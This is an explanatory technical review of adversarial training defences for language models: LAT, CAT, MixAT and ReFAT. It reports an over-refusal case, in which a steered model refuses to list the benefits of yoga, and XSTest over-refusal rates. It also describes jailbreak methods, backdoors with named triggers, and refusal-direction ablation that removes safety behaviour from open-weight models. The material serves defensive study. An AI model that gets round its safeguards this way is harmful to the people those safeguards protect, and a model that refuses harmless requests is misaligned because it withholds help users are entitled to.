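If f is only the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, LAT becomes embedding-space adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues call continuous adversarial training (CAT). The adversary perturbs the input to the first layer, g is the rest of the model, and the training loops are the same. Xhonneux and colleagues set the bound on the perturbation to 0.05 times the average length of the model's token embeddings for Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B, 0.075 times for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 times for two smaller models. They trained LoRAs on all the linear layers, and the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

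They also tested a version called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack, P, with the original model on the unperturbed prompt, P₀:

m = log(P(safe) / P₀(safe)) − log(P(harmful) / P₀(harmful))

loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful answer 0.01, and the attack changes these to 0.2 and 0.3. Then m = −0.92 − 3.40 = −4.32, and the loss is 39.9. Training reduces the loss until m reaches 2. A stronger preference for refusal would increase the loss again, which keeps the model close to the original so that it doesn't collapse into refusing everything.

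### Why would this help against text?

A user who attacks a chatbot can only type text, but neither kind of training uses text attacks. Casper and colleagues do not expect attackers to have access to the activations. They argue that LAT can still help because attacking activations is a relaxation of attacking text. Every prompt produces some set of activations, but many sets of activations correspond to no prompt. If a model behaves well throughout a region of activation space, it also behaves well on any prompt whose activations fall in that region. They also expect deeper layers to represent concepts more compactly, so one perturbation might stand in for many differently worded prompts. The argument doesn't establish that jailbreaks fall within the region that training covers.

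Perturbations to token embeddings usually don't correspond to replacing one token with another. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so an adversary limited to a perturbation of length 0.05 can cover only 3.5% of that distance. Attacks such as GCG also add new tokens to the prompt, which embedding-space training doesn't do.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical explanation of why CAT works. They study a simplified transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights. Each prompt lists N examples, each a vector x with a label y = w·x, followed by a new x whose label the model has to predict. Because w changes from one prompt to the next, the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

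An embedding matrix first maps each x to a vector of length d. During training, the adversary shifts each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the last M examples themselves, before the embedding, by up to ρ each. This stands in for a string of adversarial tokens at the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

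(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Take singular values of 2 and 1. The second factor is then 17/1 = 17 with no adversary in training, 17/2 = 8.5 with ε = 1, and 17/17 = 1 with ε = 2. A larger perturbation of the embeddings in training gives a lower limit on the error under attacks on the input.

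The proof has several limits:

- It gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error need not fall as ε rises.
- Part of the limit is a constant that does not shrink with ε.
- The singular values come from training, which itself depends on ε. The calculation above holds them fixed.
- Fu and Wang could not solve the real training problem directly, so they replaced its loss with a larger one that has an exact solution.
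- The inputs in the theory are continuous, so an attacker can shift them by tiny amounts. A real attacker has to swap or add whole tokens.

The last limit is the most serious, because it leaves open the gap between small shifts and whole words.

The theorem also requires d to be no larger than the length of x. Llama-2 meets this requirement if x represents a token as a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary, since its vocabulary has 32,000 entries and d = 4,096.

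The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values of the embedding matrix both hurt robustness. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their variance and call the result ER-CAT. The win rate in the table comes from Alpaca-Eval, corrected for length.

| Model | GCG success, CAT → ER-CAT (%) | PAIR success, CAT → ER-CAT (%) | Win rate, CAT → ER-CAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 36.7 → 65.1 |
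| Mistral 7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 15.8 → 29.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 45.7 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 77.1 → 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 41.8 → 40.4 |

Fu and Wang interpret this as a better trade-off, which fits the Llama-2 results well but the Llama-3.1 results badly. Besides adding a penalty, ER-CAT lowers the weight on the adversarial loss from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, and this alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful and slightly easier to attack. Varying the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. All the runs used ε = 0.05, so they do not test the theorem's main prediction, which is about larger perturbations. Better support for that prediction comes from Xhonneux and colleagues' Gemma runs, in which larger attacks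 tended to produce more robust models.

### Starting from a text attack

*MixAT* (2025) deals with the gap between small shifts and whole words by moving the starting point. CAT searches a small ball around the embeddings of the plain harmful request. MixAT first rewrites the request with PAP, an attack that paraphrases it persuasively, and then searches a ball of the same kind around the paraphrase:

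perturbed input = embeddings of the paraphrase + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The paraphrase makes the large jump, and PGD makes the fine adjustment. Paraphrases take little compute to produce, so training takes about as long as it does with CAT. For each batch, the program starts from paraphrases with probability α and from plain requests otherwise.

The researchers compared this with simpler mixtures on Zephyr 7B. They ran seven attacks and counted a request as broken if at least one succeeded. A higher XSTest score means less over-refusal.

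| Training | PAP success (%) | GCG success (%) | At least one attack succeeded (%) | XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Embedding perturbations only (CAT) | 25.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

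Training on paraphrases helped against rewritten requests but did little against GCG's strings of odd tokens, while training on embedding perturbations worked better against GCG than against rewritten requests. Training on both in separate batches produced most of the gain, and starting from the paraphrase mainly reduced over-refusal on this model. The success rates all differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which fits a test of 40 requests, so the difference between 22.5% and 15.0% would be three requests.

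MixAT still caused over-refusal in some cases. On Llama-3 8B, its XSTest score was 40.0%, compared with 98.0% before adversarial training and 48.4% for CAT. Adding GCG examples to the training made Zephyr harder to attack but took about eight times as much compute.

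## How much robustness did latent adversarial training add in the first experiments?

Latent adversarial training gave its clearest gains on backdoors, where ordinary training against harmful answers had mostly failed. It also helped against jailbreaks, but how much more it helped than training against simpler embedding attacks depends on which program judged the answers. It made models forget chosen subjects more thoroughly, though a little retraining restored much of the knowledge.

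These results come from Casper and colleagues, who used an untargeted adversary, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who mostly used a targeted one. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, so the papers are not independent.

### Failures missing from the training data

Casper and colleagues began each experiment by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on clean data, which contained none of the triggers, using LAT, random perturbations of the same size, or adversarial training on the input. The input adversary changed pixels in images and token embeddings in text.

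A model can gain robustness by losing ordinary accuracy, so the researchers used several perturbation bounds, saved many versions of each model and compared the best trade-offs. Suppose one version scores 80% on ordinary images and 30% under attack, another 78% and 40%, and a third 77% and 35%. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so it is excluded. The other two form a Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises how good the available trade-offs are.

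The table shows how much more LAT improved this area than adversarial training on the input did.

| Model and task | Test | LAT's extra improvement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classifying images | 18 types of attack not used in training | 68% |
| ResNet-50, classifying images | Backdoors triggered by a small patch | 68% |
| ResNet-50, classifying images | Backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image | 1.5% |
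| DeBERTa-v3-large, finding descriptions of injuries | Misleading texts written by people | 1.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, finding descriptions of injuries | Backdoors | 1.0% |

The percentages compare two improvements, so they don't give the gain in points of accuracy. For images, every version on the frontier came from LAT. In most runs of adversarial training on pixels, most versions of the model were less robust to the 18 unseen attacks than the model had been before the training.

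The text classifier's backdoors were eight specific sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times in the poisoned data. One, labelled as containing no injury, described an AI accident that badly hurt people. LAT did best among versions that balanced ordinary and robust performance fairly evenly, but other methods gave the best trade-offs on parts of the frontier.

The results on Llama-2 7B Chat were mixed. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, plus eight keywords that each led to a nonsensical sentence. Further training on 10,000 good answers then had to make the model forget the rest. They measured forgetting by the loss on the unwanted text, which rises as the model becomes less likely to write it. They ran the whole experiment on two datasets:

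- **Anthropic's helpful-harmless data.** LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training. For the bad answers, all the methods gave about the same trade-off, because the good and bad answers were so similar that forgetting one kind meant forgetting the other.
- **BeaverTails.** LAT was better at making the model forget bad answers, but embedding-space training was better at removing the backdoors.

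The planted backdoors were the same in both, so the choice of clean data determined which method performed best. In some runs, each of the three methods made the model more likely to produce the backdoor text, although none of the training data contained it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could not detect this increase.

The comparison also favours LAT a little, because Casper and colleagues could tune which layer it perturbs, whereas adversarial training on the input has no layer to choose. They did not test jailbreaks.

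### Jailbreaks on Llama-2

Sheshadri and colleagues did test jailbreaks, using an adversary that pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. They compared refusal training on plain requests with two versions that added attacks, one on the token embeddings and the other on both the embeddings and four deeper layers. They also trained with R2D2, which searches for adversarial text during training. They ran each method with three random seeds and averaged the results.

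The attack rows below show success rates as judged by StrongREJECT, a grading program that uses GPT-4o. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search similar to GCG. "Harmless requests answered" is measured on requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones. Compute is the number of forward and backward passes during fine-tuning, relative to refusal training.

| Llama-2 7B Chat | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Refusal + embedding attacks | Refusal + embedding and latent attacks |
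|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 46.4 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| MT-Bench score | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Harmless requests answered (%) | 97.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| Direct request (%) | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (%) | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling (%) | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| AutoPrompt (%) | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
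| GCG (%) | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many-shot with GCG (%) | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Compute | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

The full recipe matched or beat R2D2 on everything except AutoPrompt, with about 730 times fewer passes. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a smaller saving in GPU hours, about 36 times, because a GPU can process many candidate texts at once. They also tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but training became unstable.

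The comparison with R2D2 is weak evidence about LAT itself, because refusal training with embedding attacks alone did nearly as well for the same compute. PAIR's success rate fell by 9.2 points when the researchers added embedding attacks. It fell by another 0.5 when they added latent attacks, but that is smaller than the variation between seeds. Latent attacks also lowered GCG's success rate from 1.9% to 0.7%, which is more convincing but comes from only three runs. They lowered the MT-Bench score too, from 0.622 to 0.586, a drop much larger than the variation between seeds.

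### A different judge

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the Llama-2 answers with the judge from HarmBench, the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues. By this judge's scores, many more attacks succeed, and latent attacks account for a much larger share of the gain in robustness.

| Attack | Judge | Refusal training (%) | Refusal + embedding attacks (%) | Refusal + embedding and latent attacks (%) |
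|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | StrongREJECT | 12.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | HarmBench | 31.7 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| Prefilling | StrongREJECT | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling | HarmBench | 22.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 |
| GCG | StrongREJECT | 21.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| GCG | HarmBench | 49.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

With the HarmBench judge, latent attacks account for almost half of the total drop for PAIR. The methods rank in much the same order with both judges, but the choice of judge would change whether a developer finds LAT worth the loss in MT-Bench score.

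StrongREJECT is probably more accurate, since its designers built it to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. The researchers still found false positives when they checked it by hand, so the real attack success rates may be lower than the tables show. A gap of half a point between two methods could also come entirely from grading errors.

### Llama-3 and the untargeted adversary

Sheshadri and colleagues ran LAT on Llama-3 8B Instruct with a targeted adversary and with an untargeted one. Both versions include embedding attacks. The success rates come from StrongREJECT.

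| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Original | Refusal training | With untargeted LAT | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench score | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Direct request (%) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (%) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (%) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
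| AutoPrompt (%) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG (%) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG (%) | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Compared with refusal training, targeted LAT cut the success rates of PAIR and GCG to about a quarter and halved the success rate of prefilling. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. No Llama-3 run used only embedding attacks, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the latent attacks.

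Untargeted latent adversarial training did about as well as the targeted version against direct requests, AutoPrompt and many-shot prompts, and it barely lowered MMLU scores. But prefilling attacks succeeded nearly three times as often as they did after plain refusal training, and GCG attacks about twice as often. Prefilling starts the model partway into a harmful answer. An adversary that only suppresses refusals may seldom put the model in that position during training, which would explain the weakness, although the researchers did not test this.

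The models probably complied with harmless requests slightly less often than the figures show. A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so it would have counted a refusal worded differently as a helpful answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked the Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively hard to jailbreak, but a harmful request framed as a question about a history lesson still worked.

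The first experiments used only models with fewer than 10 billion weights and did not show that the method works on larger ones. Later comparisons have also used small models. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) includes LAT as a baseline on Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion weights. The choice of training dataset also affected the results.

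### Removing backdoors

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models from a public competition. Each had been trained on deliberately poisoned human feedback, so it gave harmful answers whenever a secret string appeared in the prompt. They assumed a developer would know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but not what triggers it.

They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model to prefer one reply to another. Its loss uses the same quantity m as CAPO, which rises as the model comes to favour the safe reply over the harmful one more than the original model did:

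loss = −log σ(βm)

With LAT, the adversary perturbs activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to minimise −log σ(−βm), which is the model's loss with the two replies swapped. With β = 1 and m = 2, the model's loss is 0.13 and the adversary's is 2.13. If a perturbation lowers m to −2, the model's loss rises to 2.13 and the adversary's falls to 0.13. The model then trains to raise m with the perturbation still applied.

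A separate reward model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results. A higher score means a safer answer.

| Trigger | With trigger: original | With trigger: DPO | With trigger: DPO + LAT | No trigger: original | No trigger: DPO | No trigger: DPO + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
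| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

DPO alone made the models safer on prompts without the trigger but left most of the backdoor's effect in place, and on one model the triggered answers got slightly worse. Adding LAT brought every triggered score to zero or above. On average, it raised triggered scores by 8.2 points over DPO alone and lowered scores on prompts without the trigger by 0.1.

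LAT did not completely remove the backdoors. The trigger still lowered the reward score by 2.0 points on average and by 3.9 points for "ILoveAppleJuice". Reward scores have no natural unit, and the paper does not report what share of triggered answers were still harmful.

The researchers repeated the experiment after adding approximate triggers to the training prompts. A team in the competition had reconstructed these triggers. They helped DPO less than LAT did. DPO averaged −5.0 with the approximate triggers, far below the 1.9 that LAT reached with no knowledge of the trigger. LAT and the approximate triggers together reached 2.6. MMLU was slightly under one point lower with LAT than with DPO, except in one run with approximate triggers, where it was 2.3 points lower.

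The gains are much clearer than in Casper and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, perhaps because the adversary was optimized to elicit the same kind of behavior as the trigger. In the competition models, the trigger leads to harmful answers, which the targeted adversary is also optimized to elicit. In the earlier experiments, the trigger led to a nonsensical sentence that the untargeted adversary was not specifically optimized to elicit.

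### Forgetting Harry Potter

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. One published method rewrites the Harry Potter books with generic names and details, then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten text. Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss that makes the original text less likely, and then a latent adversary that tries to make the model produce the original text.

GPT-4 graded how much each model's continuations revealed about the books. A clear reference counts as 1, a typical but not unique theme as 0.2, and anything less as 0. If one of ten continuations contains a clear reference and two contain typical themes, the familiarity score is (1 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.14.

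| Llama-2 7B Chat | MMLU (%) | Ordinary prompts | Spanish | Jailbreak prompt | Summary in the prompt | Book text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Rewritten text only | 46.3 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| With the extra loss | 45.6 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| With the extra loss and LAT | 43.9 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

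The published method had already removed around 90% or more of the familiarity. Compared with the same training without an adversary, LAT cut what remained by between an eighth and two thirds, and the model lost 1.7 more points on MMLU. The largest cuts were for Spanish prompts and prompts with a plot summary, neither of which resembles the training text.

### Forgetting dangerous knowledge

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The training text consisted of documents on these subjects rather than questions, so a lower score shows that the forgetting carried over to a different format.

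Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two existing methods on Zephyr 7B. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the text the model should forget. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, trains the activations directly. It picks a random vector u of length 1 and, for each token, minimises

on text to forget: ‖h + δ − 6.5u‖²

on other text: 1,200 × ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the token's activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is its value in the original model, and δ is the perturbation that LAT adds. If u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the target is (3.9, 5.2, 0). With h = (2, 1, 3) and no perturbation, the first loss is 1.9² + 4.2² + 3² = 30.25. On other text, shifting one entry of h by 0.1 from its original value adds 1,200 × 0.01 = 12 to the loss. The model therefore learns to move its activations on the unwanted subject to a meaningless point while barely changing its activations on other text.

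The adversary tries to make the model predict the forbidden text again. It worked best on the layer just before the one where RMU applies its loss. In the table, AGIEval is a set of questions from human exams, and "relearning" is a test described below.

| Zephyr 7B | MMLU (%) | AGIEval (%) | Biology (%) | Cyber (%) | Biology after relearning (%) | Cyber after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
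| Original | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent + LAT | 56.6 | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU + LAT | 58.0 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 43.0 | 31.0 |

Adding LAT to gradient ascent removed much more of the model's biology knowledge and restored most of its lost MMLU score, though its cyber score hardly changed. Adding LAT to RMU lowered accuracy on both subjects to the level of guessing, while MMLU fell by 1.2 points and AGIEval by 2.1.

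### Does the knowledge come back?

A model that scores no better than chance may still hold the knowledge. To check, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on two examples of the forbidden text, up to 20 times, and took its best score along the way. A model could not learn enough biology from two examples to answer a broad set of questions, so a large recovery in its score must come mostly from knowledge still in the weights.

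Averaged over both methods and both subjects, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. For RMU on biology, unlearning without LAT left the model 30.6 points below the original, and relearning regained 18.4 of those points, or 60%. With LAT, the gap was 37.5 points, and relearning regained 18.0, or 48%.

The table supports a weaker claim than Sheshadri and colleagues' conclusion that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. After relearning from the two examples, models regained about as many points with LAT (15.9 on average) as without it (15.7). They regained a smaller percentage of the gap with LAT because the gap was larger to begin with. Models trained with LAT still ended about five points lower, which is a real benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained with gradient ascent but not LAT returned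 to the original model's biology score and had almost nothing left to regain.

This bears on the main hope for LAT, that it removes the internal mechanisms behind a bad behaviour and does not merely hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it, and they did not examine the models' internals. Their relearning test shows that much of the knowledge survived unlearning. For refusal, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how LAT changes a model's activations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*.

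## Can the training attack be reduced to one direction?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses most of its compute to search for perturbations. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search by removing one direction, the refusal direction, from the model's activations during training. In the first tests, ReFAT models mostly kept refusing when an attacker removed that direction, and LAT models did not. ReFAT models also resisted text jailbreaks about as well as LAT models, and training them took roughly a ninth as many passes through the model. Other groups that re-ran ReFAT got weaker results, and researchers disagree about which direction the training should remove.

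### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared how 13 open-weight chat models respond internally to harmful and harmless instructions. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The researchers used 128 instructions of each kind and computed

r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

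f = r / ‖r‖

Here h is the activation at one layer and at one of the tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. The calculation is the same as for a computed steering vector, with harmful prompts as the positive examples. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate for r. The researchers tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

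Directional ablation, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations at every layer and token, made all 13 models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Anyone with the weights can make the ablation permanent by changing all the matrices that write to the residual stream, which has the same effect as editing the activations. The altered Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the HarmBench test requests. The altered Llama-2 7B did so for 22.6% with its default safety instructions in the system prompt and 79.9% without them. MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family. A defence that depends on this one direction therefore gives little protection to a model whose weights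 are public.

### Do jailbreaks lower the refusal component?

If text jailbreaks also work by reducing the component along f, removing that component during training would imitate many attacks at once. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence that jailbreaks work this way in Qwen 1.8B. When they attached an adversarial string to 128 harmful instructions, the component fell to about its level on harmless instructions. Random strings of the same length left it high. They tested only one adversarial string on one model.

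Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, ran a larger test on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of jailbreak templates written by people. For each attack, they took the requests on which it had succeeded and computed the average shift in the activation of the last prompt token:

shift = (average of h over the disguised requests) − (average of h over the original requests)

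They then measured the cosine similarity between this shift and −r, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, with f = (0.6, 0.8, 0) in place of r, a shift of (−2, −1, 0) has a similarity of 2 / 2.24 = 0.89 with −f, and a shift of (0, 0, 3) has a similarity of 0. All four attacks moved activations against the refusal direction on all three models, with similarities well above those for a random control direction.

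A second experiment restored the component. While the model read a successful jailbreak, the researchers reset its component along f to c, the average for the original harmful requests:

h′ = h − (f·h)f + cf

The attacks then mostly stopped working. This shows that a high refusal component is enough to block them, but not that they succeed by lowering it. Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse almost anything by raising the component, so the same edit might also block a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

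Yu and colleagues checked that the edit did not damage the models. Llama-3's MT-Bench score, for example, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, which would be evidence that the model was not simply refusing everything. But in the text they describe this check as a test of the restored models, while in the table they label the rows as ablation, so it is unclear which edit the scores belong to.

### Is ablation the worst case?

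Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could choose. To test this, they took requests that each model refused and compared the refusal direction of a given layer with 99 random vectors, all of length 1. They added each vector to the residual stream and ranked the vectors by how far they shifted the model from the refusal towards the harmful answer. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

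Random vectors are a weak baseline because in 4,096 dimensions they barely overlap with any given direction. Even the best aligned of 99 random unit vectors would have a component of only about 0.04 along the refusal direction. Almost any direction that affects refusal would beat them, so the ranking shows little more than that this direction matters. A proper test would compare it with a perturbation of the same size from projected gradient descent, which LAT uses, but Yu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

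The test also differs from ablation because it adds a vector of fixed length, while ablation removes the whole component, whatever its size. In the formulas, the score is log P(refusal) divided by log P(harmful answer). This ratio rises as refusal becomes less likely, but the text treats a low score as unsafe. The formulas also add the refusal direction, which made models refuse more in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. These may be printing errors, but they make the result hard to check.

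### How ReFAT works

ReFAT fine-tunes a model with LoRA on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. It also uses 150 XSTest prompts to limit over-refusal. Unlike targeted LAT, it needs no harmful answers. The training program repeats these steps:

1. Every four training steps, it runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the current model and computes r for each layer. The direction moves as the weights change, so an old r goes out of date.
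2. With probability p = 0.5, it removes the refusal direction from the activations of the harmful prompts. In Llama-3 8B it does this from layer 8 to layer 32.
3. It updates the LoRA weights to make the refusals more likely, and the helpful answers more likely on harmless prompts, whose activations it never edits.

The loss is

−p log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

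Suppose the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9 normally and 0.1 with the direction removed. The first two terms of the loss come to 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 1.20. If training raises the 0.1 to 0.6, they fall to 0.31. Training therefore mostly pushes the model to refuse when the direction is removed and it lacks its usual signal. The finished model runs without any such edit.

Computing the directions takes 64 extra prompts every four steps, or an average of 16 per step, which is half of a batch of 32. ReFAT therefore needs 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step, compared with 11 of each for LAT and for embedding-space training (CAT).

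Yu and colleagues define the removal in step 2 inconsistently. Their text describes ablation, but their loss and pseudocode subtract the whole vector r. When they attack finished models, they use a third version, which sets the component along r to its average on harmless prompts. The table shows the effect of each version on h = (2, 1, 3), with f = (0.6, 0.8, 0), r = 5f and a harmless average of 1.

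| Edit | Formula | New component | New representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (f·h)f | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) |
| Subtracting r | h − r | −3 | (−1, −3, 3) |
| Harmless average | h − (f·h)f + f | 1 | (1.4, 0.2, 3) |

They introduced the third version because Llama-3's activations on harmless prompts are not centred on zero along f, so setting the component to zero can leave the model refusing or push its activations outside their normal range. They left it out of training because it slowed the program down and hardly improved the results. All three edits are special cases of LoReFT, but they give attacks of different strength. A developer who follows the text would train a different model from one who follows the pseudocode.

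### ReFAT's results

The table gives all the main results. The first six columns are attack success rates, averaged over three judges. "Templates" are jailbreaks written by people. The XSTest column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The MT-Bench grader was an open model instead of GPT-4.

| Model and training | Ablation (%) | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) | Templates (%) | Direct request (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | XSTest (%) |
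|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3 8B** | 53.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
| Refusal training | 50.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.66 | 64.4 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 36.5 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 45.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0 |
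| ReFAT | 10.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 85.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 41.1 | 7.02 | 58.9 | 92.4 |
| Refusal training | 70.0 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 6.70 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 44.6 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 6.97 | 57.2 | 80.0 |
| CAT | 67.2 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 6.85 | 57.6 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 21.1 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.94 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
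| **Gemma 7B** | 92.8 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 6.60 | 52.0 | 89.2 |
| Refusal training | 44.2 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 6.46 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| CAT | 64.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 6.50 | 50.9 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 18.8 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 6.53 | 52.4 | 88.7 |

ReFAT's largest lead is against ablation, the attack it trains on. LAT lowered ablation's success rate on Llama-3 only from 53.3% to 45.0%. Ablation may fall outside the region LAT covers, because LAT limits the size of its perturbations and applies them at a few layers, whereas ablation removes the component everywhere. Yu and colleagues did not test the reverse case, a ReFAT model under a perturbation found by gradient descent.

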